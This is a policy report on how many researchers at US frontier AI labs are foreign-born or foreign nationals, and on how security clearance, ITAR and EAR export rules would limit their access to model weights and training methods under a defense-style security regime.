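# Foreign-born researchers at US frontier AI labs and the limits of defense-style security

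## Defense security rules and the immigration status of AI researchers

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The American labs recruit worldwide, and many of the people who build their models come from abroad. Some are now US citizens, while others hold green cards or temporary visas. US defense contractors recruit under tighter limits because federal rules base access to military secrets and weapons technology partly on citizenship and nationality. A contractor often either cannot put a foreign engineer on a sensitive project or needs the government's permission to do so.

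As AI models have become important to military and intelligence work, some lawmakers and security analysts have called on the labs to adopt defense-style protections. The US government took a partial step toward this on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, but Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the settlement covered only those two models and that the government could impose the same controls on another lab's next model.

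### What a frontier lab has to protect

The best-known asset is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, focused its study of AI theft on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to build. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early models by now. A thief who has the file avoids those expenses and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the file itself may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. The copy then works without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Defenders are helped by the size of the files, which run to terabytes and make a large unauthorized transfer easier to spot, and by the fact that most uses of a model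 do not require anyone to read the weights directly.

Training methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A single method may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventor's memory, and some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

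Stolen weights and stolen methods also differ in what the thief gains. Stolen weights work at once, but they are only one model, which will age. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no finished model to run, but could have made each of its own language models far more useful.

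Labs also hold unreleased models. According to Just Security, the internal version of a model is typically more capable and less constrained than the public one. An employee who can query it therefore has something outsiders lack, even without copying any files. Some of the most sensitive work happens before release, when staff test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The answers can be information that the government controls. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think today's commercial security products cannot defend any internet-connected system against a nation-state.

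A foreign intelligence service could try to get all of this by hacking, but an employee's help would make it much easier, because the employee already has a badge, a password and colleagues' trust, and may know which results matter. RAND lists bribery, extortion and "candidate placement" (getting an agent hired) among 38 ways to attack a lab's weights, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. At the workshop behind the 2026 report, participants ranked human intelligence (spying through people) above every other kind of threat to training methods. These judgments are about what an adversary could do, and provide little evidence of how often it happens.

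Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access steals, leaks or sabotages. The federal definition for defense contractors, in the *Acronyms and Definitions* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". Unwitting harm matters for AI labs because much of what worried the workshop participants was ordinary indiscretion, such as saying too much in a conference talk, which an employee of any nationality can do.

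Coercion threatens some researchers more than others. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), describes two approaches. In one, Chinese state programs offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space in return for what they know. The other is pressure, and the senators, citing a 2025 report, consider people with family or financial ties to mainland China particularly exposed to it. Officials who can reach a researcher's parents can apply pressure even if the researcher has no sympathy for the Chinese government.

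### What defense-style security includes

"Securing labs like defense contractors" refers to a whole system of protection that includes personnel rules. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the requirements for companies that handle classified information. The company needs a facility clearance, which is a finding that it is eligible to receive such information, and the government examines whether foreigners own or control it. Each employee who will see classified material needs a personal security clearance, which the government reserves almost entirely for US citizens, and must also have a job-related "need to know" the particular information. The system also includes approved vaults, guarded areas, monitored computer systems and rules for visitors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must also have a security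 officer and an insider threat program. Export controls are a separate body of law that covers unclassified technology, and showing such technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export to that colleague's country.

Proposals for AI labs borrow from this system to different degrees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and sweeping proposal in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called for data centers with no connection to outside networks, sealed government-style facilities for research staff, close scrutiny of the hardware supply chain, approval from several people before any code runs, and "extreme personnel vetting and security clearances". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would reserve the strict regime for the most dangerous models and leave low-risk ones unregulated.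 His measures for the top tier include government-audited data centers, a new classification system for models and the methods behind them, federal vetting and clearance of staff, and continuous security training.

The number of employees such a regime would affect is debatable. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that even RAND's highest security level would not put a whole company inside a sealed facility, because most work in a lab requires no direct access to the full weights. Many of the measures also apply regardless of nationality, such as a rule that two people must approve a risky action. Barring foreigners from a model would not by itself make a lab's networks, buildings or supply chain more secure.

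### The ladder of statuses

Where personnel rules do apply, their effect on a researcher depends on legal status. Temporary visa holders face the most restrictions. They include foreign students and recent graduates with permission to work for a limited time in their field, holders of the H-1B (an employer-sponsored visa for jobs that require specialized education) and holders of the O-1 (for people with a record of extraordinary ability). Green-card holders are lawful permanent residents, who can live and work in the country indefinitely, and they face fewer restrictions. Export law treats refugees and asylees, who have received protection from persecution, much like green-card holders. Citizens, whether by naturalization or by birth, face the fewest restrictions.

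Three similar terms cover different groups of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* defines "foreign-born" for statistical purposes as anyone who was not a US citizen at birth. People who later become citizens are still foreign-born, but a child born overseas who is a citizen at birth through an American parent is not. In the defense contractor rules, "foreign national" means anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States. Export law uses the term "foreign person". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs civilian export controls, excludes citizens, green-card holders, and protected refugees and asylees from that term.

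| Status | Foreign-born? | Foreign national? (defense contractor rules) | Foreign person? (export law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizen | No | No | No |
| Naturalized citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Green-card holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refugee or asylee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Temporary visa holder (H-1B, O-1, student work permission) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Official usage is less consistent than the table. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats "foreign national," as used in its own regulations, as a synonym for "foreign person," which contradicts the defense rule. The *Foreign person* entry in the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers arms exports, also excludes green-card holders and protected individuals. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a university guide to export rules, notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. Even within the Code of Federal Regulations section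 on defense contractors, a green-card holder can be a "U.S. person" under one entry and a "foreign national" under another.

Anthropic described the June 2026 order as covering "any foreign national", while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described it as covering any "foreign person". The difference can determine whether someone is able to go to work. An Anthropic engineer with a green card would lose access under the ordinary meaning of "foreign national" but keep it under that of "foreign person".

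Lin, a hypothetical researcher, leaves Chengdu at 22 for a doctorate in California. During her studies, her first lab job on student work permission and her later work on an H-1B, she is foreign-born, a foreign national and a foreign person. She is also a citizen of the People's Republic of China (PRC). At 33 she receives a green card and is no longer a foreign person, so her employer can show her technology that would have required an export license the week before. Because she is still a Chinese citizen, she remains a foreign national under the defense rules and would still appear in the count of PRC nationals that the two senators asked each company to supply. At 39 she becomes a US citizen and is no longer a foreign national. She also drops out of the senators' count, because China does not recognize dual nationality. Of the three categories, only "foreign-born" still describes her.

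Her parents have spent those seventeen years in the same apartment in Chengdu. She calls them every Sunday, and an old classmate of hers works for a Chinese AI company. If an official could frighten her through her parents when she was 32, the same official could do it when she is 40 and probably knows far more worth stealing. Her change of status does matter, because a citizen can't be blackmailed with the loss of a visa, and her years in the United States give an investigator a longer record to check. But a rule based only on immigration status would treat her differently under each of her three statuses, even though her family ties stayed the same.

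### The dispute over access

Supporters of restrictions argue from the size of the possible loss. In their letter, the senators compare the theft of weights to the theft of a finished product rather than a blueprint, and nobody can take back a file once a rival state has copied it. On this view, a lab should deny access to the weights to anyone a hostile government can pressure, however loyal that person may be, because misjudging one employee could give away the work of thousands. Arnold argues that prosecuting spies after a theft is inadequate when the aim is to prevent it. Aschenbrenner accepts that security will slow research down, but he prefers an American lead that grows at 90 percent of its former speed to one that rivals steal as fast as it grows.

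The argument against such rules is that the US lead in AI depends on the people they would exclude. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) says that foreign-born researchers power the American advantage in AI, and Just Security warns that shutting them out would send some of the best to foreign competitors. On the evening of the June order, Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that a general rule of this kind could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models. Clearances might not solve the problem either. AI Frontiers doubts that the government could complete background checks on a large fraction of the researchers a secret national project would want, since so many of the best come from China. A separate RAND study of the government's options also lists harm to US competitiveness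 among the risks of overly strict security requirements.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The senators asked which roles, if any, are too sensitive for PRC nationals, but did not call for a general ban on foreign staff. The Just Security article accepts that labs may have to keep some Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests, and it calls for the deepest vetting for the few people who could move raw weights. Aschenbrenner guesses that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any given breakthrough.

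The effect of a restriction therefore depends largely on which asset it is meant to protect. A lab can probably limit access to model weights tightly without disrupting most researchers' work, so a nationality rule for that access would affect relatively few of them. Restricting access to training methods would be more disruptive, because the people who need to know a method include those who invented it, and a researcher barred from that knowledge could not, in practice, do the job.

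## How many frontier AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign nationals

No frontier lab publishes a breakdown of its researchers by birthplace, citizenship or immigration status. The companies hold much of this information, because US employers must check every new hire's right to work. Outsiders have to estimate the numbers from conference papers, contributor lists, leaked memos and visa approvals. That evidence leaves little doubt that people from abroad do a large part of American AI research. It is much weaker on how many are still foreign nationals, and nationality would determine whom an access rule shuts out.

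### The senators' request for numbers

Senators Grassley and Banks tried to get the figures directly in April 2026, when they sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. In the text that Banks's office released, the senators asked each company how many people have "direct or indirect privileged access" to model weights or closely related assets. They also asked how many PRC nationals the company employs, how many of those have the same access, and how the access figures had changed over time.

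The released letter sets a deadline of May 26, 2026. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gives May 20, but the letter is the better authority. By early December, none of the nine companies appears to have made its answers public, though some may have replied privately.

Full answers would let anyone calculate what share of the people with access to the weights are PRC nationals, and so what share a ban limited to weights would remove. No other source makes this possible. The company-wide count would be less useful. At Amazon or Microsoft, it would mix AI researchers with people in retail, sales and cloud services. It would also combine green-card holders with recent graduates on student work permission, although export law treats them differently, and it would leave out the Indian, British and Canadian citizens whom the June order also covered.

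### Researchers who publish

For a 2023 study, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University drew up three lists of 100 researchers at US institutions, based on AI papers from 2010 to 2021. The lists ranked researchers by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, a measure of how many of a person's papers are often cited. Because some people appeared on more than one list, there were 217 researchers in total. CSET searched their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, and classed at least 152 of them, or 70 percent, as foreign-born or foreign-educated. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

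The category could include an American who took one degree abroad, since the analysts looked for foreign study as well as foreign birth. But they did not count anyone whose background remained ambiguous, so they may have missed some immigrants. They had no systematic information on citizenship or visas and made no claims about legal status.

The people on these lists also differ from the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities while publishing, most of those from abroad were over 45, and the data end before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. The list of most-cited researchers is the closest to industry, since 61 of its 100 members worked for companies. The high foreign share does not seem to be limited to universities, because 69 people on that list were foreign-born or foreign-educated, compared with 71 on the more academic list of most-published researchers.

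A longer series comes from NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, sampled researchers with accepted papers and used the country of their undergraduate degree as a stand-in for origin. For the 2019 conference, *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) credited two-thirds of the top-tier papers at US institutions to scientists with undergraduate degrees from other countries. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), MacroPolo reported that people with American or Chinese undergraduate degrees together made up 75 percent of the top researchers at US institutions for the 2022 conference, up from 58 percent in 2019.

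*AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives separate shares for the two countries in 2019, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives them for 2022. Both pairs add up to MacroPolo's own totals. The Economist later applied the same method to the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

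| NeurIPS year | US undergraduate degree | Chinese undergraduate degree | Other or unknown | Where the split appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31% | 27% | 42% | ITIF |
| 2022 | 37% | 38% | 25% | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2025 | About 35% | About 35% | About 30% | The Economist |

In each of the three years, roughly two-thirds of the researchers at US institutions had no known American undergraduate degree. The Chinese share rose between 2019 and 2022, and the share from all other countries fell.

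The Chinese share in 2025 is less certain than the table suggests. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued MacroPolo's series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). They used AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, and found that the Chinese-educated share of researchers working in the United States had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. Adding that to MacroPolo's 38 percent gives about 42 percent, seven points more than The Economist's estimate. Samples this large would rarely differ so much by chance, so the two teams probably classified people differently, for instance when they could not find an author's degree or had to decide who counted as working in the United States.

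Ma and Yang also found in the Carnegie data that 57 percent of the researchers in their sample earned their undergraduate degrees in China. That figure covers the whole conference, including people who have never worked outside China, so it does not measure the Chinese share of the American workforce.

The country of someone's undergraduate degree is a fair indication of where they grew up, but not a reliable one of their citizenship. Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, would count as Chinese in every edition of this series, even after she became an American. If she had come at 18 to study at Berkeley, she would have counted as American while she was still a PRC national. MacroPolo blurred this distinction by using "foreign nationals" for people who worked outside the country of their first degree. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes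 the 2022 figure more precisely, as the share of top researchers at US organizations who had graduated from Chinese universities.

The conference sample also includes many people outside the industry. MacroPolo counted graduate students, and estimated from the 2019 data that losing all international students would shrink the US pool of researchers by nearly 20 percent. It assigned researchers to the United States if their institution was headquartered there, so someone at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing could add to the American total. Staff at frontier labs are probably underrepresented. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, and people who cannot publish their work do not appear among conference authors.

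Some figures attributed to MacroPolo are unreliable. A website that presents itself as the think tank's archive carries an essay called *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, which is dated June 9, 2020 but uses data from the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The site credits the essay to Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot, but CSET's citation of the original lists Ishan Banerjee and Sheehan. The site's version of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* puts the share of top Chinese-educated researchers who remain in China at 11 percent. MacroPolo's original figure for 2019 was 34 percent, and Ma and Yang give 57 percent for 2022 and 69 percent for 2025. The essay also claims that more than 65 percent of AI researchers at top US institutions were foreign-born by 2024. That is close to the other estimates, but the essay cannot corroborate them because of these discrepancies.

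The best broad figure on citizenship comes from the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by US universities. These graduates are an obvious recruiting pool for the labs, so foreign nationals are likely a substantial share of new research hires. The figure cannot be applied to lab staff as a whole, because some graduates leave the country, others later become citizens, and labs also hire people with foreign doctorates or no doctorate.

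### Evidence from the labs

Meta is a rare case where researchers' birthplaces became public. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants who had studied in other countries, according to Metz and Tan's *New York Times* report later that year, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. A memo the newspaper had seen listed seven as born in China.

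Eleven people chosen to launch a new team are not a representative sample of a company's research staff. They still matter to the security debate because researchers at this level are among the hardest to replace and probably need wide access to a lab's methods. Their citizenship is a separate question, since some may have become Americans years ago. The Economist mentions a leaked list of the new lab's researchers that described half of them as being from China, but does not explain whether "from China" meant birth, citizenship or education.

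For OpenAI, the best evidence is a list of contributors to GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. The Economist examined the backgrounds of 483 people on the list and found that 15 percent, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is less than half the Chinese share among conference authors at American institutions, so conference data may exaggerate the labs' dependence on Chinese-educated staff.

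The two groups are not directly comparable, however, because OpenAI's contributors included people in marketing, design and leadership as well as researchers. The number of researchers among the 483 contributors is unknown. If it were 300, and all 72 graduates of Chinese institutions were among them, those graduates would make up 24 percent of the researchers. The 15 percent figure also leaves out anyone who moved from China before university, and it does not measure how many contributors were born in other places, such as India, Canada or Europe.

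Statistics about founders often come up in the same debate. *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, used the 2025 Forbes "AI 50" list of promising startups. Of the 42 US companies on the list, 25 (60 percent) had at least one immigrant founder. They included OpenAI, co-founded by Elon Musk (South Africa), Ilya Sutskever (Soviet Union) and Wojciech Zaremba (Poland), and Anthropic, co-founded by Jack Clark (Britain). Across all the companies, nine founders came from India, eight from China and three from France.

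This is a percentage of companies, and the percentage of founders who are immigrants may be much lower. If every company had four founders, and one founder in five was an immigrant, about 59 percent of companies would have at least one immigrant founder even if immigrants were spread among them at random. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the foreign-born share of founders, let alone of employees. Most of the companies are also not frontier labs, and a list of startups leaves out Google and Meta. The figure does support the narrower point that immigrants helped found two of the leading labs as well as staff them.

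### What visa approvals measure

Unlike all of these sources, visa records concern legal status directly. Employers must petition the government to hire someone on an H-1B, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services publishes approvals by company. Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, an October 2026 *Newsweek* article about the company's warnings to investors. Metz and Tan report that Meta had about 6,300 approvals in 2025, second only to Amazon.

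Both numbers count H-1B approvals, not people. An approval allows a company to employ someone but doesn't prove that the person started work or is still there. Employers also need approvals to extend a worker's stay or hire an H-1B holder from another company, so one person can account for several. Anthropic's 219 approvals cover about six years, during which some of the workers may have left or received green cards. Meta's total covers one year but the entire company, including engineers who work on advertising systems, social networks and headsets. The gap between the two companies reflects their size far more than their reliance on foreign AI researchers.

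H-1B data also leave out most of the statuses a foreign-born researcher can hold, including O-1 visas, student work permission after graduation, green cards and naturalized citizenship. Lin would have been missing from the data during her first lab job, appeared while she was on her H-1B, and disappeared again at 33 when she received her green card, without changing employers.

The number of foreign nationals at Anthropic could therefore be higher than 219, because that figure leaves out other visas and green cards, or lower, if many of the 219 have left or become citizens. The approvals still show that the company has sponsored many foreign workers, and that a rule against foreign nationals would affect more than a few exceptional cases.

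### From birthplace to legal status

The number of foreign-born researchers at a lab can differ widely from the number that an access rule would exclude. Two hypothetical labs each have 1,000 researchers, 650 of them born abroad. At the first lab, 300 of the foreign-born researchers have become citizens, 200 hold green cards and 150 are on temporary visas. A citizens-only rule would exclude 350 people, and a rule based on the export-law term "foreign person" would exclude 150. The second lab has recruited more recently, so only 100 of its foreign-born researchers are citizens, while 150 hold green cards and 400 are on temporary visas. The same rules would exclude 550 and 400 people there. No public data show which of these labs OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind resembles more closely.

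CSET cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates from leading US doctoral programs in AI planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship once eligible. Most of the older researchers in CSET's own study had arrived before 2010, so many have probably been eligible for citizenship for years. A lab that hires people straight out of doctoral programs would have a larger share of researchers on temporary visas.

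Country of birth also affects how long a green card takes. In one common category, for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, CSET put the wait for Chinese applicants at about four years. Indian applicants whose cases the government was reviewing in November 2022 had already waited at least 11 years. A blanket rule against foreign persons would therefore keep an Indian researcher in that category away from a model for much longer than a Chinese colleague who applied at the same time, even though the senators are concerned about espionage by China.

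The table sets out the public evidence for each group. "Unknown" means that there is no usable count for any frontier lab.

| Group | Best public evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born, whatever their citizenship | 70% of 217 leading US-based researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated (CSET); roughly two-thirds of NeurIPS authors at US institutions had no known US undergraduate degree; all of Meta's first 11 superintelligence hires were immigrants | High that the share of researchers is large; moderate that it is a majority at the labs; low for any exact percentage |
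| Naturalized citizens | None | Unknown |
| Green-card holders | None | Unknown |
| Refugees and asylees | None | Unknown |
| H-1B holders | 219 approved beneficiaries at Anthropic in fiscal 2021–2026 (Rahman); about 6,300 approvals across Meta in 2025 (Metz and Tan) | High for the approvals; low for how many holders now work there, or work on AI |
| O-1 holders and graduates on student work permission | None | Unknown |
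| All foreign nationals | Nearly half of new AI-relevant US doctorates go to non-citizens (White House); Anthropic confirmed that it employs foreign nationals | High that labs employ them; low for their share of research staff |
| PRC nationals | No public replies to the senators; 15% of 483 GPT-5 contributors had a Chinese degree, whatever their citizenship (The Economist) | Low for their share of staff; unknown for access to weights |

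## How clearance and export rules decide who may have access

Most of the limits that legal status places on a researcher's work come from three sets of federal rules. The industrial security rule covers classified information, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons technology, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military applications. All three restrict access to particular information. They generally do not prevent a company from hiring foreigners, but they affect an employer when a foreign employee needs to see something they cover.

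### Security clearances

The industrial security rule applies when a company needs classified information to carry out a government contract. To see it, the Code of Federal Regulations requires each employee to have a need to know, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a clearance high enough for the information, which may be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

A lab cannot clear its staff in advance on the chance that the government will want their help. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and the company may request clearances only for the minimum number of people the work requires. The rule forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees". The company can start the process for a new recruit before their first day, but only once they have accepted a written offer.

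Only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance. *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, traces this limit to Executive Order 12968. Naturalized citizens can apply on the same terms as people born in the country, and can prove their citizenship with a US passport or naturalization certificate. Green card holders are not eligible, however long they have held the card. At a company that does classified work, the security officer and the head of the insider threat program must be citizens with clearances, and the senior manager also needs a clearance.

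Citizenship only makes a person eligible to apply for a clearance. Applicants complete a long questionnaire, the SF 86, which asks about relatives and contacts abroad. The employer may check that the form is complete but may not use the answers for anything else, so the government, not the employer, judges an employee's family ties.

Officials use national guidelines, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), to decide whether to grant a security clearance. Family abroad does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials consider how close the relationship is, whether it could expose the applicant to pressure or divide their loyalties, and whether the relative's country is known to target Americans for sensitive information. Casual and infrequent contact matters little, while deep and long-standing ties to the United States help the applicant. If doubt remains, officials must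 decide in favor of national security and refuse the clearance.

Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, could apply for a clearance once she becomes a citizen at 39. She calls her parents every week, which is too often to count as casual or infrequent contact, and China is a country that officials would worry about. In her favor, she has spent her whole adult life in California. Two careful officials could reach different conclusions about her. The process at least examines family ties, which a rule based on immigration status ignores.

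#### The exception for non-citizens

The government can give a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) only if the person has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract, no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves. Contractors must otherwise make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access.

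Many AI researchers could make a good case that their skills are unusual, but a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) would still not give them access to much of the work. It excludes Top Secret information, intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, material on secure communications, and anything US officials have not approved for release to the employee's country of citizenship. A British researcher might be able to join a Secret-level project on military logistics, for example. But US officials are very unlikely to have approved secret AI work for release to China, so an LAA is close to useless for a PRC national, even one with a green card.

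#### How long it takes

A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to LawAI, a research institute that studied how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. A Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which is held in separate, tightly restricted programs, can take six months to more than a year. If no adverse information has come up, citizens can sometimes start earlier on temporary eligibility, which normally lasts no more than a year. People with a recent investigation at the right level, such as former staff of a government laboratory, can usually transfer it instead of undergoing a new one.

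Non-citizens cannot get temporary eligibility. A green-card holder who needs a full clearance has to become a citizen first and then wait for the investigation. For Lin, citizenship would take six years and the investigation several months or more.

The clearance process also screens out some Americans with no foreign ties. LawAI says the standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage applicants, especially those from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

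### Weapons technology under ITAR

ITAR, which the State Department runs, also covers unclassified information. It controls "technical data", which the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines mainly as information required to design, develop, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article. The definition also includes software directly related to a defense article, but excludes anything in the public domain and the scientific, mathematical and engineering principles that universities commonly teach.

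A company needs a license before it discloses technical data to a foreign person, unless an exemption applies. The rule, as published on the legal database Lexaris, covers oral, visual and documentary disclosure by any means. Explaining a missile component to a foreign person at a whiteboard in San Francisco can therefore require a license, just as mailing the drawings overseas can.

The State Department decides whether to grant the license by looking at the employee's countries, including any where the employee used to be a citizen. Under section 120.50, which CustomsMobile reprints, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". According to the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide *Deemed Exports*, the State Department also considers country of birth.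 But the regulation refers only to citizenship and permanent residency, so birthplace should matter only as a sign that someone may have been a citizen there.

The State Department normally denies ITAR licenses for China. The January 2025 text of section 126.1 on FindLaw places China under an outright policy of denial, along with Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Russia is under a similar policy with narrow exceptions for space programs. Most ITAR exemptions are unavailable for these countries, and anyone who learns of a completed transfer to one of them must tell the State Department immediately. The length of the licensing process therefore hardly matters for a PRC national on a temporary visa. Applicants whose countries are not under such a policy have a realistic chance of a license.

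Because ITAR counts past citizenships, it can restrict a former Chinese citizen more than a current one. Suppose that Lin's cousin Chen also grew up in Chengdu, but emigrated to Toronto, became a Canadian citizen and gave up his Chinese citizenship. A California lab later hires him on an H-1B. Showing him technical data would be an export to both Canada and China, and the policy of denial would apply. Once Lin has her green card, ITAR treats her as a US person, so she can see the same data without a license even though she is still a Chinese citizen.

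ITAR has a more flexible rule for dual nationals, in the eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*. It lets an approved foreign company share unclassified technical data with staff from other countries without a separate license if, for example, it screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, a home or a salary there. Just Security recommends this test as a model for American labs. The exemption itself would not help Chen because it covers employees of foreign organizations. A lab's London subsidiary might qualify if it was already authorized to receive the data, but the parent company could not use the exemption for its own staff in California.

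### Civilian technology under the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR, which cover a far wider range of technology than ITAR. The EAR treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export". The definition on the BIS website excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. Letting a foreign engineer use a finished program is therefore not a deemed export of its code.

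According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer needs a license only if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign employee, sending the same technology to the employee's home country would require a license, and no exception applies. A British engineer might therefore be allowed to see a design file that a Chinese colleague could not see without a license.

Much information can be shared with anyone without a license. Published information is generally outside the EAR, and so is "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Universities rely heavily on this exclusion. A frontier lab can use it for work it intends to publish, but not for proprietary methods. Those methods may still need no license, because many technologies subject to the EAR are not on the Commerce Control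 List, the government's list of items with specific restrictions.

The EAR also differ from ITAR in counting only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In one BIS example, an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even while visiting the United States. Chen would count as Canadian, so he could access technology that requires a license for China but not for Canada. If someone's status is unclear, BIS determines which country the person has stronger ties to, based on family, profession, finances and employment.

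A researcher's current employer can also matter. BIS gives the example of an Indian engineer who used to work for an organization on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. An American company that hires him needs a license only for technology that requires one for export to India. If he is on sabbatical instead, sharing technology with him counts as sharing it with the organization, so the company needs a license even for proprietary technology that could normally go to India without one. A lab that hosts a visiting academic from a listed Chinese university could need a license for the same reason.

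#### Applying for a license

According to Just Security, each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be diverted to someone who should not have it. BIS can approve the application on condition that the employer follows a technology control plan, its written procedures for who may access the technology. License exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers PRC nationals.

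The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until the license arrives. Section 750.4 of the EAR gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, although certain checks can pause that period. Three months is short compared with a Top Secret investigation, but it can be a large part of a frontier model's development. The team might have moved on to another model by the time the researcher returns.

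BIS stresses that the EAR do not prohibit or regulate hiring foreign nationals. While a license is pending, the employee can keep working on anything that doesn't require it. How much the wait disrupts their work depends on how much of the job involves controlled technology, and at most AI labs that share has so far been small.

### When the rules apply to an AI lab

Most of the work at a frontier lab is neither classified nor clearly export-controlled. Researchers write code, collect data, run experiments and test models for commercial products. A new way to train a chatbot is valuable and kept secret, but it is not information required to build a missile, and no general rule puts it on the Commerce Control List. A PRC national on an H-1B can lawfully do this work today without an export license.

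The government could change this by classifying some of the work. It cannot declare a private company's research secret at will, because the general classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A classified contract would bring part of a lab's work into the system, and a national AI project might too. The government can also place a secrecy order on a private inventor's patent application, and ITAR then treats the information as technical data. A lab avoids this if it keeps its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

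Adapting a model for a weapon could also trigger ITAR, even if nothing about the work is classified. If a lab trained a version of its model to guide a drone to targets, that software might be "directly related" to a defense article. The original general-purpose model would not become technical data merely because the military used it to summarize documents.

Contracts can add further limits. According to the University of Pittsburgh's guide, some export-controlled projects are restricted to US citizens. Lin, a green-card holder at 35, could not work on such a project, even though both ITAR and the EAR would allow a green-card holder to see the technology. These limits normally apply only to people on the project, so the rest of the company is unaffected.

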